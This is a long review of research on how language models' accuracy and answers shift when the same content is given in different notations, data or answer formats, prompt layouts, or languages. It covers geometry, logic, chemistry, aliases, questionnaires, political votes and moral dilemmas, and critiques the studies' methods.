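Writing 1/2 for 0.5 hardly changes the calculation, but other changes of notation can change it a great deal. A right-angled triangle with short sides of 5 and 12 has an area of ½ × 5 × 12 = 30. If the problem instead gives the positions of the corners as vectors, the solver has to find two sides by subtraction, take their cross product and halve the length of the result.

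Jawandhia, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Representation Robustness in Large Language Models for Geometry*, presented 158 school problems in ordinary geometric language, in coordinates and in vectors. They call the test GeoRepEval. These are the results for four of its 11 models:

| Model | Ordinary | Coordinates | Vectors | Right in all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 77% | 78% | 72% | 66.5% |
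| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60% | 53% | 46% | 40.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 56% | 54% | 49% | 46.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21% | 14% | 13% | 4.4% |

Vectors were usually the hardest form. Haiku got 25 problems right in ordinary language but wrong in vectors, and only 4 the other way round, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. For GPT-5.1 the split was 11 to 5, which could easily be due to chance.

Jawandhia and colleagues conclude that models rely on habits tied to particular notations. They checked that longer prompts and denser symbols did not explain the whole gap, but they did not measure how many steps each version takes. By their count, the vector method for a triangle's area needs 19 operations. A model with a 1% chance of error at each operation would get the area right 83% of the time, even if it understood vectors perfectly. Those errors alone could produce a gap as large as Haiku's.

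They also had six models rewrite the coordinate and vector problems in ordinary language before solving them. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on vectors rose from 45% to 97%, which they take as proof that the notation had been lowering it. But its accuracy also rose from 58% to at least 95% on the ordinary versions, which needed no rewriting. Something else about the new procedure must have helped, perhaps the second call to the model or a change in how it gave its answers.

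The original scores also look too low. GPT-5.2 gave the same answer to all three forms of 82% of the problems, but it got all three right on only 46%. It therefore gave the same answer three times and was marked wrong on more than a third of these school problems. The prompt required strictly formatted replies, and violations counted as errors, so some of these answers may have been correct but rejected for their format, as happened when Atta-Duncan's parser rejected scientific notation. People reviewed 15% to 20% of the answers by hand, which makes a simple marking error less likely but does not explain the pattern.

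Writing a word problem as an equation can also make it easier, because setting up the equation is part of solving the problem. In *Representation Robustness under Executable Reasoning Constraints in Large Language Models*, Nath, Graf and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.2, on 85 algebra problems presented as stories, as equations and as equations put into words. In one story, George rides out of town at 20 miles an hour, walks back at 3, and is away for six hours. The equation is x(1/20 + 1/3) = 6, which already relates speed, distance and time. The story also asks how far George went, which could mean one way or both, while x in the equation is the one-way distance. The gaps between the three versions were nonetheless modest. Having the models answer by writing Python code did not consistently narrow these gaps, and for Llama 3.3 70B it widened them.

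### One problem in several formal languages

Logicians and programmers have many ways to write the same rule. Abi Akl, Gandon and colleagues (2026), in *Are you Talking Logic to Me?*, give these versions of "everyone who has flu has influenza", among others:

| Notation | The rule |
|---|---|
| First-order logic | ∀x (Has(x, flu) → Has(x, influenza)) |
| CLIF | forall x (has(x, flu) implies has(x, influenza)) |
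| TFLPLUS | -(+H0-+H0) |

CLIF replaces the logical symbols with English words and keeps everything else. The TFLPLUS line seems to lose content, because "has flu" and "has influenza" both become H0, so the rule then means only that everyone with a certain property has that property.

After training on at most a few hundred examples in each notation, the larger of two small models scored 0.69 in English, 0.51 in CLIF and 0.28 in first-order logic, where 1 is perfect. These scores come from only 61 test problems. They also measure how quickly an old, small model learns a notation, so they are weak evidence about models that have already seen a great deal of logic. In *Do Diagrams Help Large Language Models Reason?* (2026), Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o-mini both did slightly better on logical puzzles in symbols than in prose.

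In another kind of test, the model has to *write* the notation. In *Intermediate Languages Matter*, Beiser, Penz and Musliu (2025) had seven models translate English logic problems into four formal languages, then passed the translations to a program to solve. Averaged over the models, 65% of the problems were solved correctly with first-order logic, 60% with NLTK (the same logic in a different syntax), 54% with ASP and 46% with Pyke.

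The comparison between first-order logic and NLTK comes closest to changing only the notation, because both go to the same solver. Their scores differ by 5 points, which is within the margin of error. ASP and Pyke express problems as rules for a program to apply, and Beiser and colleagues had to leave them out of one set of problems because these two languages could hardly express it. Much of the gap therefore probably comes from what the languages can express. However, one small model, DeepSeek-8B, did much better with first-order logic (33%) than with NLTK (16%), so syntax can matter for some models.

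Rewording the English can reduce accuracy more than changing the syntax. In *Are LLMs Stable Formal Logic Translators in Logical Reasoning*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026) replaced some words with synonyms, and GPT-4's accuracy as a translator fell by about 22 points. When a problem mentioned "the student" in one sentence and "the pupil" in another, the model often gave them different symbols, so the solver could not infer that both symbols referred to the same person.

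*Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2026) argues that the choice between code and prose is not what limits a model's performance. Part of its argument is a mathematical model that assumes prose has all the irrelevant variation of code plus some of its own. This assumption largely guarantees the result that code is at least as good as prose.

### One molecule in several notations

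Chemists usually write molecules as systematic names or as SMILES strings, which list the atoms in the order of a walk through the molecule. The systematic name of acetic acid is "ethanoic acid", and its SMILES string is CC(=O)O. In *Molecular Representations for Large Language Models*, Runcie, Imrie and Deane (2026) compared these with their own format, MolJSON, which lists every atom and bond in a JSON record.

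They asked GPT-5 to count the bonds on the shortest path between two atoms in each of 2,919 molecules. It was right 98.5% of the time with MolJSON, 92.2% with SMILES and 82.7% with names. With SMILES it also used 1.8 times as many tokens as with MolJSON. This is a gap in the work required, since MolJSON lists the bonds to be counted, while a reader of SMILES or a name has to reconstruct them first. (MolJSON also changes the layout, so the comparison is not purely one of notation.)

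GPT-5 found writing a notation much harder than reading one. It converted 92.3% of SMILES strings correctly into MolJSON but only 43.5% into names, so it must have correctly read most of the strings it failed to name.

*Rethinking Molecular Text Representations for LLMs* (Raja, Morris and Chai, 2026) tested 16 models with nine notations for molecules on eight tasks, and no notation was best for every task. InChI, an identifier that includes the chemical formula and therefore the number of atoms, worked best for counting atoms. For matching a molecule to an English description, systematic names were among the best notations for all 16 models, probably because they contain words such as "acid" that also occur in the descriptions.

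Some of the notations also omit information. The plain SMILES string for the amino acid alanine, CC(N)C(=O)O, is the same for the molecule and its mirror image, while a longer version of SMILES distinguishes them. The plain and longer strings belong to the same equivalence set for a question about the number of carbon atoms, but not for a question about which mirror image the molecule is.

A better test of dependence on form keeps to SMILES but starts the string from a different atom. Alanine, for example, can be written as C(C(=O)O)(N)C, which has exactly the same content. *MolecularIQ* (2026) found that such rewriting consistently lowered accuracy, as did renumbering the arbitrary labels that mark where rings close. These results are the clearest evidence from chemistry that models depend on familiar strings. Reasoning models may depend on them less. In *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence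 of Large Language Models* (2025), o3-mini could name many of the same molecules from reordered strings as from standard ones.

### Other names for the same thing

Replacing "The New York Times" with "NYT" is a small change of notation. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) used Wikipedia's redirects, which send readers from one name to another, to collect 15,888 alternative names for the subjects of 14,672 facts. They asked 13 models the same questions using both the usual and the alternative names.

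Differences in spelling, such as "J M Coetzee" for "J. M. Coetzee", usually didn't change the result. Alternative names and abbreviations changed it much more often, and initialisms like NYT were especially hard. In a preliminary test, Pythia-12B, an older open model, was right under one name and wrong under the other in 23.7% of pairs. It was right only under the usual name in about 2,800 pairs and only under the alternative in 608.

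These failures may come from missing knowledge rather than inconsistent use of it. The model may not have learned that two names, such as David Guetta and his pseudonym Jack Back, belong to the same person. A separate test suggests that such gaps are common. When Nishida and colleagues asked Pythia-12B directly whether two names belonged to the same thing, its balanced accuracy was 52%, barely better than guessing.

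The model still did not store its knowledge separately under each name. For questions that used the usual name, accuracy depended on how often the training text mentioned the person or thing under *any* name. Once Nishida and colleagues accounted for this total frequency, the frequency of the usual name made almost no difference.

### What strong models still find difficult

For capable models, number words, percentages and small changes in spelling now seem nearly harmless. Exact fractions also seem nearly harmless for GPT-OSS 20B, but not for the Qwen and Mistral systems that ran without reasoning. *Shaping Schema via Language Representation as the Next Frontier* (2026) reports that GPT-5-chat made no errors when simulating logic circuits in four notations. However, describing the circuits in English took nearly four times as many output tokens as the most efficient notation, so a change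 of notation that no longer affects accuracy may still make an answer slower and more expensive.

Reasoning can also close the gap between notations. *Hob-VL* (2026) asked models to identify things in images, with the questions either in logical symbols or in English. With reasoning off or at a minimum, all eight configurations did better in English, by 3.7 to 14.0 points. One model, GLM, scored 31.3% with symbols and 35.0% in English. With reasoning on, it scored 73.7% with symbols and 72.1% in English.

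Rare digit scripts and the systematic names of complicated molecules were still difficult for strong models in these tests, especially when the model had to write the notation as well as read it. Most of the models date from 2024 and 2025, and many ran with little or no reasoning, so the newest systems may do better. Testers could find out how much of any remaining gap comes from the notation itself by giving a model the unfamiliar notation but letting it reason at length and answer in a familiar one.

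## Experiments that change only the layout or format

Researchers use the word "format" for several different things, and it is easy to take a result about one as evidence about another.

| What changes | Example | What may change with it |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental formatting | `Answer: B` or `ANSWER - B` | Hardly anything |
| Format of the supplied data | A price list as JSON or as a table | The length, and which relations the format can express |
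| Format of the required answer | `12` or `{"answer": 12}` | The work of writing the reply, and whether software can read it |

Changing incidental formatting is the cleanest way to test whether a model's behaviour depends on structure, because the change adds no content and no extra task. Requiring a particular answer format is a less clean test because it is partly an instruction, so a model can get the answer right and still fail by ignoring the format.

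### Spaces, separators and capital letters

Much of the concern about incidental formatting goes back to Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. They wrote a small grammar of prompt formats that varied the capitalisation of labels such as "Passage", the separator after each label, the spacing between fields and the numbering of options. For each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, they drew ten formats at random and compared a model's accuracy with the best and worst of them.

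For LLaMA-2-13B, an open model, the gap between equivalent formats reached 76 points. The median gap across tasks and models was 7.5 points, but only ten formats were tried, and trying more could have widened it but not narrowed it. GPT-3.5 had a median gap of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.

No format was good for every model. When one of LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B beat the other by at least 2 points in one format, it lost by at least 2 points in a different format about 14% of the time. Comparing models in a single format could therefore lead to choosing the wrong one.

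In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on altered questions from eight benchmarks. Some alterations were typos, paraphrases or added phrases. Others were *padding*, which puts five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end of the text. Only the padding group consists entirely of incidental formatting. The table shows how many points models lost under the worst alteration in two of the groups, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

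| Model | Padding | Typos and other changes to words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.8 | 9.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.9 | 6.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.7 | 7.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 16.5 | 8.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.6 | 9.4 |

Padding lowered the two small models' scores more than typos did. It barely affected the two commercial models, though typos lowered their scores by several points. The models had to reply with the letter of an option, so the small models could have lost some points by replying in another form.

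Romanou and colleagues also report that alterations to the prompt account for about half of the variance in correctness for most open models, and for more than a quarter in the commercial ones. This sounds worse than it is. If p is the share of an item's forms that a model gets right, and P is its overall accuracy, then

prompt share = average of p(1 − p) / (P(1 − P))

The numerator is the average squared Invariance Gap. Suppose a model always gets 80% of the items right and gets each of the others right in half of its forms. Its accuracy is 90%, and the formula gives 0.05/0.09, or 56%, even though the form never affects 80% of the items. The share covers typos and added phrases as well as padding. It also includes sampling noise because each prompt ran only once, so Romanou and colleagues call it an upper bound.

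Applying two alterations in succession to questions from the MMLU benchmark lowered Qwen3 8B's accuracy by up to about 45% for some pairs, far more than either alteration alone. The order of the alterations also affected the result. The pairs include typos and paraphrases, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of layout, but it is evidence that testing changes one at a time can underestimate their joint effect on a small model.

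### How much comes from the marking

*Flaw or Artifact?* argues that much of the sensitivity in earlier studies came from how researchers scored the answers. It tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates that GPT-4o wrote. The templates differ in wording as well as format, such as whether they label the options with letters or numbers.

The conventional way to mark a model's response to a multiple-choice question is to take the option to which the model gives the highest probability as its answer. The study compared this with letting the model write a reply and asking another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to judge whether the reply matched the right answer.

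Under conventional marking, Gemma-2 9B's accuracy on a set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. The ranking of the four open models also varied less between templates, with the average correlation rising from 0.30 to 0.92 (1 means an identical order).

This comparison changes both how the model answers and how its answer is marked. If a model is about to begin its reply with "The correct option is", the probabilities it gives to A, B, C and D at that moment may be a poor guide to which one it will eventually name. The judge avoids this problem by marking the option named in the reply.

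A judge is not always necessary, though. For maths problems, the conventional software, which already simplified expressions and recognised equal ones, gave rankings about as stable as the judge's.

Sclar and colleagues also ranked probabilities in most of their tests, so their figures may overstate how much the models' written answers would have changed. But their prompts included worked examples showing that the answer comes immediately after the label, so the probabilities at that point should be more informative than in a prompt without examples. The gaps between formats were even larger when they compared the text of the replies with the expected answers, although strict matching may have caused some of the increase.

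Average accuracy as marked by a judge can also hide inconsistency, because changes on individual questions can cancel out. People marked Gemma-2's replies to 50 of the science questions under all 12 templates. On 7 of these questions, the model was right under some templates and wrong under others, although its accuracy on the whole benchmark hardly varied. Across all six benchmarks, correctness stayed the same under every template for 73% of the questions checked, but for only 52% of those on graduate-level science.

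*Flaw or Artifact?* treats the 73% as evidence that templates have minimal impact. That is reasonable for any one template, since an independent 2.6% chance of a different result under each of the 12 would produce that figure. The 73% is less reassuring for anyone who needs the same question to get the same answer every time.

The second is a reply that a person would accept but a program cannot use. In *Format Sensitivity Index*, Mehta (2026) gave four older open models the same questions with five different instructions on how to answer. One was to return a JSON record with a single field and no Markdown (a simple markup for headings, lists and tables). Phi-4 still opened 85% of its replies with a Markdown code marker. The software could read only 2.8% of its replies, and its accuracy in this format was 0.7%.

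A lenient judge would have marked many of those replies as correct, but a program expecting bare JSON would have crashed. Qwen2.5 72B did not have this problem, and its best and worst formats differed by only 2.4 points on average. Differences in readability explained most of the differences in accuracy in Mehta's test. However, replies were limited to 24 tokens, which left little room for reasoning when the instruction asked for it before the answer.

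A study can easily mislead if it reports only a judge's marks or only a strict parser's, because the judge shows whether the model reached the right answer and the parser shows whether a particular program could have used the reply.

### The format of the supplied data

McMillan (2026), in *Structured Context Engineering for File-Native Agentic Systems*, asked 11 models to write database queries. The models first had to look up the database's structure in files in one of four formats: Markdown, JSON, YAML (which uses indentation where JSON uses brackets) or TOON (a newer, more compact format).

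Average accuracy was 75.4% with YAML, 74.9% with Markdown and 72.3% with either JSON or TOON, and the differences were not statistically significant. Accuracy varied much more for some individual models.

| Model | YAML | Markdown | JSON | TOON | Spread in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 78% | 78% | 76% | 76% | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84% | 83% | 85% | 83% | 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 92% | 86% | 88% | 90% | 5.4 |
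| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84% | 72% | 73% | 75% | 12.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58% | 71% | 51% | 63% | 20.1 |

The average barely changes between formats because the models do better with different ones. Haiku scored 12 points higher with YAML than with Markdown, and Maverick scored 13 points lower. Their combined average is 71% for YAML and 71.5% for Markdown. Someone who saw only those averages would conclude that the format made no difference to either model, so a developer who uses one model needs the figures for that model.

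Some of the spread is due to chance, since each model attempted each task only once per format. With 100 questions and a true accuracy of 75% in every format, chance would produce an average spread of about 9 points among four formats, and occasionally one of 16. Maverick's spread of 20 points is larger than that, but Haiku's 12 could be due to chance. McMillan gives a range of 1.6 to 5.4 points for the spread of models from the leading laboratories, but that range leaves out Haiku.

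The models also had to search the files, so the test measures more than how well they read each format. When Maverick received the whole description in its prompt, it scored 74.8%, higher than with any of the four formats when it had to search. TOON files were about 25% smaller than YAML files, but models used 38% more tokens when searching them, partly because some models lacked suitable search terms for an unfamiliar format. In the worst case, Haiku needed 16 searches to find what had taken it 3 in YAML.

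Average scores also differ little between most table formats. *LTEM* (Kim, Kang and Jung, 2026) tested five models on 4,356 questions about 1,089 artificial tables, each written in six formats. The average score was between 80.8% and 81.3% for five of the formats, including Markdown, HTML and CSV (plain text with commas between the cells), and 77.7% for LaTeX, a typesetting language. Much of the gap came from replies that software could not interpret, which made up 2.7% of replies with LaTeX and about 0.1% with the other formats.

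The questions may have been too easy to reveal differences between the formats, because the test kept only those that two small models both answered as expected. More than half of the tables had merged cells or more complicated structures, which Markdown and CSV cannot express. For a question that depends on which columns a merged heading covers, the Markdown and HTML versions do not belong to the same equivalence set. Markdown still scored well, which suggests that few questions depended on such details.

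On HiTab, a collection of real tables with elaborate headings, LaTeX (29.2%) did about as well as HTML (29.5%). The results differ between the two collections, so it is hard to recommend any table format in general.

Converting data between formats can also lose content by accident. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models trained on several tool formats, says that early versions of the conversion software omitted or distorted parts of the descriptions of how to use a tool. Fixing this raised accuracy on a tool-use test from 74.65% to 76.98%. The 2.33-point gain equals most of the gap between the best and worst formats in McMillan's averages, so an unnoticed fault in a converter could be mistaken for an effect of the format itself.

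### The format of the answer

Programs usually need a model's answer in a fixed structure, and producing that structure may interfere with the reasoning. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) compared free-form replies with replies in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX on competition maths, graduate-level science and logic puzzles. The six open models lost between 0.9 and 6.6 points on average when the prompt asked for a format. Three of the four commercial models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost nothing on average.

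Marking software missed some correct maths answers among the markup, which again inflated the measured loss. The loss shrank when Lee and colleagues used a model as judge instead. They also tested systems that enforce a format by blocking any token that would break it. For the open models, most of the loss came from asking for the format, and enforcement added less. There were exceptions, such as GPT-5.4 nano, a commercial model whose maths accuracy fell by 59 points when the system enforced XML.

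A model can avoid most of the loss by solving the problem in free text and then converting the answer. This suggests that the open models could still solve the problems but had trouble reasoning and formatting at the same time.

In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) found that requiring a JSON format greatly lowered even Haiku 4.5's accuracy. On the hardest level of a competition maths benchmark, Haiku scored 88.7% when it could reason freely and 52.5% when it had to fill in a long JSON record with fields for the known values, the approach, each step and its verification. It scored 80.7% when it had to cover the same points in ordinary prose, so the extra content explains only a small part of the drop. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% both when reasoning freely and when filling in the JSON record.

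The contrast with Lee and colleagues' result for Haiku probably comes from the harder problems and the longer record. The token limit cut off many of Haiku's replies, much as it did the Qwen replies in scientific notation in Atta-Duncan's test. But GPT-4o mini still lost 28 points after Fan raised the limit enough to prevent this.

Fan attributes the results to spare capacity, arguing that a strong model has enough to reason and format at the same time and a weaker one doesn't. But Haiku and Sonnet had almost the same accuracy when they could reason freely, so a developer couldn't have inferred from those scores that Haiku had less spare capacity. This makes the explanation hard to test without an independent measure of spare capacity.

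### Same accuracy, different choices

The studies above all count right answers. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (Parikh, 2026) used 31 questions with many right answers, such as "Name a tree", so that accuracy could not change. Each model answered each question four times in plain text and four times in each of five formats. The prompts requested the format, but nothing enforced it.

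To measure how unusual an answer is, Parikh calculated its *surprisal*:

surprisal = −log₂ q

where q is roughly the share of the other 43 models' answers that are the same. An answer that makes up half of the others' answers has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one that makes up a quarter has 2 bits.

| Requested format | Change in average surprisal | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| JSON | −0.22 bits | Yes |
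| XML | −0.19 bits | Yes |
| YAML | −0.09 bits | No |
| CSV | −0.09 bits | No |
| Square brackets | +0.13 bits | Yes |

Average surprisal fell from 1.80 bits in plain text to 1.58 in JSON, equivalent to a rise in q from about 29% to about 33%. This change is modest compared with the "collapse" in the paper's title. A few models changed much more. DeepSeek-V3.2 went from 2.63 bits to 1.32, or from about 16% to about 40%. Only six of the 44 models changed significantly when tested individually, all towards more common answers.

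Most of the narrowing in JSON came from different models agreeing with one another more often. Each model's own answers varied almost as much as in plain text. For the prompt "Pick a word", the share of replies that were "serendipity" rose from 41% in plain text to 64% in JSON and 65% in YAML. YAML can therefore narrow the answers to a particular question, even though it had no reliable effect across the 31 questions.

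Parikh suspects that the main cause is training models to use tools, which they mostly do in JSON and XML. The result for square brackets fits this idea, since brackets also add structure but made the answers more varied. However, the request was worded only one way for each format, so the wording could have caused some of the effect.

If a model switches from birch to oak when the format changes, no measure based on right and wrong answers can detect the switch, because both are trees and both answers are correct. Accuracy is 100% in both formats, the full-consistency rate is also 100%, and McNemar's test has no changed results to count. A tester has to compare the answers themselves, for example by calculating the total variation distance between the two sets.

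When Claude Fable 5 was asked for a colour 20 times in plain text and 20 times in JSON, all of the JSON answers were "cerulean" and none of the plain-text answers were. The distance between the two sets of answers is 1, the largest possible.

The choice of colour is not a mistake in either form, but the request for JSON gives no information about which colour the user wants. How a model picks among equally good answers makes no difference to a program that extracts a date from an invoice, but it could matter a good deal in one that recommends books or simulates survey respondents, especially if the developer chose the model after chatting with it in prose.

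### Where format still matters

With short inputs, the layout of the data now seems to have almost no effect on the strongest models' accuracy. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) tested five models on questions about an invented universe whose facts appeared in Markdown, plain lines, prose or tables. Up to about 64,000 tokens, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and the three smaller models all answered 98% to 100% of the questions correctly in every format.

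Scores differed more between formats when the text was much longer. With the full set of facts, nominally 512,000 tokens, Sonnet 5 scored 86.7% with plain lines, 81.7% with tables and 66.7% with either Markdown or prose. About three-quarters of its wrong answers in Markdown were statements that it had too little information. Gemini's best and worst formats differed by only 6.7 points at the same length. Each score comes from 20 questions asked three times, so a gap of 20 points amounts to about four questions.

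Length may explain part of this, because the same facts took about 374,000 tokens as plain lines and 512,000 as tables. It can't explain all of it, since the tables were the longest version and still scored higher than the prose. At 128,000 tokens, Haiku 4.5 did worst with plain lines, the shortest version, scoring 38% compared with at least 82% in the other formats.

The padding results show that smaller open models remain more sensitive even with short inputs. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 open models using a measure of their internal computations, and also found that larger models and those trained to follow instructions were less sensitive.

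Structured output formats can still lower the accuracy of very strong models on hard problems. Fan reports that Claude Opus 4.7 scored 96.2% in free text and 91.0% in JSON on a set of 133 results from competition maths. The net loss was 7 answers, too few to estimate the size of the effect with much precision. A developer using a strong model on short, routine tasks can probably choose a format for its cost and convenience. For very long documents, or for hard problems with elaborate answer records, it is worth testing the model and format that will actually be used.

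## Questionnaires and audits on opinions, values and character

If a model agrees with a political statement in English and disagrees with it in Turkish, no answer key shows which reply is wrong. Tests of opinions and values can therefore measure little besides consistency. Many studies still describe a model as left-wing, secular or agreeable based on its answers to one version of a questionnaire.

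### How a questionnaire is put to a model

Psychologists and pollsters wrote most of these questionnaires for people. *R.U.Psycho?* (2025) gives models the 44 items of the Big Five Inventory, a standard personality test. One item is "I see myself as someone who is talkative", and the model answers with a number from 1 to 5 to show how much it agrees. *The Narcissus Hypothesis* (2025) reproduces a version that allows only a number as a reply.

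Such a *forced choice* is easy to score, but it can produce a stance that the model would not otherwise take. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence and mentions a spot check in which five of GPT-4's six free-text answers to value questions favoured neither side.

Some models also prefer a particular label, such as "A", or position in the list. In one experiment in the review, GPT-4 chose the same position up to 92% of the time. Suppose the options are "keep the promise" and "tell the truth", and a model always picks whichever is listed first. If testers ask once, the model seems to have a firm view. If they ask again with the options swapped and average the two answers, each option gets 50%, and the model seems to have a balanced view. Testers need to report both the average and how often the two answers agree.

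Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, gave models the World Values Survey, an international opinion poll, in three languages. The results depended on whether the model reasoned before answering and whether it gave its most likely answer or a random sample. Libovický recommends dozens of samples per question.

Comparisons between models seem more robust than absolute scores. Didenko and colleagues gave 20 models a series of choices between two defensible actions, and tested 11 of the models in Russian as well as English. The order of the models, for example from most traditional to most secular, held across languages, topics and temperatures, even though scores could shift by more than 20% of the scale.

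Questions about concrete decisions may also be more stable than questions about abstract values. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), scores on a 40-item values questionnaire varied by 9.3% across five wordings of the prompt, compared with 2.5% for decisions in described situations. (These figures are standard deviations as a share of the average.)

### Opinions compared with facts

Prompt changes also affect factual questions, so an unstable opinion may reflect nothing more than a model's general sensitivity to prompts. To separate the two, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, made the same seven kinds of change to three sets of factual questions and three sets of opinion questions. They tested models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families but do not report the models' sizes. For each question and kind of change, they calculated

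consistency = (number of versions that got the most common answer) / (number of versions)

| Change to the prompt | Factual questions | Opinion questions |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 93.8% | 93.3% |
| Logically equivalent instruction | 94.3% | 92.8% |
| Spelling mistakes | 93.8% | 91.7% |
| Paraphrased instruction | 93.8% | 88.8% |
| Different option labels | 82.7% | 77.1% |
| Layout | 87.3% | 74.3% |
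| Option order | 48.5% | 32.8% |

The averages are 84.9% for facts and 78.7% for opinions. Rewording affected both about equally, but layout changes affected opinions much more than facts.

The figures for option order are suspiciously low, because with only 24 possible orders of four options, even a model that chose at random would average about 35% or more on this measure. The scoring may have compared letters instead of the options behind them. In that case, a model that always chose "agree" would look inconsistent, because "agree" would be A in one version and C in another. Kamal and colleagues say they tracked the correct answer when they shuffled options, but opinion questions have no correct answer. Without option order, the averages are 91% and 86%, so a gap of about 5 points remains.

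Part of that gap may come from the answer scales. A move from "agree" to "strongly agree" counts as a full change of answer, although it is a much smaller change than naming a different capital city. Many of the factual questions may also have been easy for the models. A better comparison would use factual questions on which a model is unsure, to show whether opinions are unusually unstable or just uncertain. The study ran at temperature zero and reports no repeated runs.

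### Political questions

Switzerland provides unusually good material for a test across languages, because the government publishes information on every referendum in German, French, Italian and Romansh. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave models the official summaries of 48 referenda and asked them to vote yes or no. These are the results for the eight models that answered enough of the questions:

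| Model | Same vote in every language | Yes in German | French | Italian | Romansh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98% | 48% | 48% | 46% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94% | 50% | 46% | 50% | 48% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 83% | 45% | 52% | 51% | 46% |
| Grok 4.20 | 83% | 6% | 17% | 10% | 13% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 81% | 54% | 60% | 56% | 58% |
| Command A | 77% | 50% | 50% | 40% | 54% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58% | 65% | 54% | 94% | 58% |
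| Mistral Large | 50% | 17% | 19% | 38% | 82% |

Llama approved nearly everything in Italian. Mistral rejected most proposals in German but approved 82% of those it answered in Romansh. It declined to answer many of the Romansh questions, so that figure is based on about 28 answers.

A model can vote consistently across languages without having a settled view. Grok voted no so often that its votes in the four languages would all have matched about 61% of the time even if they were independent. GPT-5.4's votes in German matched the actual result in 98% of the referenda. It may have memorised the results, which would make its votes consistent in any language. Barmettler ran each prompt once, at temperature zero, so some of the inconsistency may be sampling noise, though noise could hardly explain Llama's Italian votes.

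A yes-or-no vote still forces a choice. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) had 11 models produce about 74,000 passages on 14 topics, such as immigration and climate change, in 16 languages. Each model wrote ten passages for a position, ten against it and ten neutral ones on every topic in every language. Software converted the passages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and found the direction that best separated the two sides. It then placed each neutral passage along that direction, from −1 (like the case against) to +1 (like the case for). The average of these scores is the model's *neutral point*.

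Only 12% of the variation between neutral passages came from systematic differences between models, languages and topics. Language and its interactions accounted for 62% of that systematic part, and everything to do with the choice of model accounted for 12% of it. The language of the prompt therefore explained about five times as much variation as the model, but only about 7% of the total.

Amayuelas and colleagues attribute the other 88% to the wording of the prompts, since the share was almost the same when five of the models wrote at temperature zero. This probably overstates the effect of wording, because a temperature of zero does not remove differences between the tasks or errors in the scoring. The ten neutral prompts set different tasks, such as writing a news article on one aspect of climate policy and a report on another. On single passages, the scores had a correlation of about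 0.34 with human ratings, compared with 0.64 between two human raters.

Replacing a word with a synonym, such as "about" with "regarding", moved the neutral point by 0.16, which gives a baseline for the effect of language. Changing the language moved it by 0.28, less than twice as much, and changing the model moved it by 0.09. Each language had only one translation, made by Claude Opus 4.7, and another might have given different results. The neutral point can also move when the neutral text stays the same, for instance if a model argues one side more weakly in Thai than in English.

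No language pushed the models in one political direction on every topic. By contrast, *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models were most left-wing and libertarian in English and often more centrist or right-leaning in Turkish, Slovenian and Romanian. Both results could be right, because that study scored answers against fixed political statements, while the first result uses a neutral point relative to each model's own arguments in the same language.

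Estimates for single languages can be very imprecise. *Bias Beyond Borders* (2026) used 62 political statements per language and reports an average stance of −1.10 in English (95% confidence interval −2.07 to −0.04) and −0.03 in Spanish (−0.97 to 0.86). The intervals overlap, though a paired test might still find a difference. Some studies find that language has almost no effect. When *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) translated questions about disputes between countries into Russian, French and Chinese, the answers changed only marginally.

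### Moral dilemmas

When one model read a story in English about wealthy parents who refused to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she took a paternity test, it condemned the parents, but it sided with them when it read the story in Chinese. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) tests whether such reversals come from the language of the story or the language in which the model reasons. Nine models were given 847 dilemmas from an English-language forum and 1,048 from a Chinese collection, in all four combinations of story language and reasoning language.

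On the English-language dilemmas, changing the language of the story moved the share of harsh verdicts by 3.5 points on average, while changing the language of the reasoning moved it by 7.2 points. The Chinese dilemmas and a repeat of the experiment with Google Translate gave almost the same results. Individual verdicts changed more often than these averages suggest. Each model's highest rate of changed verdicts fell between 16% (GLM) and 37% (Ernie).

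Reasoning in Chinese generally made the models' judgements more lenient, but it barely changed how they ranked considerations such as harm, loyalty and fairness. The rankings had an average correlation of 0.88 across the four conditions. The models thus seem to have applied similar priorities with a different threshold for blame.

The Chinese reasoning was also about a quarter as long, so the leniency may come partly from less deliberation. Some models kept reasoning in Chinese when told to use English, although the effect of reasoning language remained larger among those that complied. Each prompt ran only once, at temperature zero, so the study has no baseline for sampling noise.

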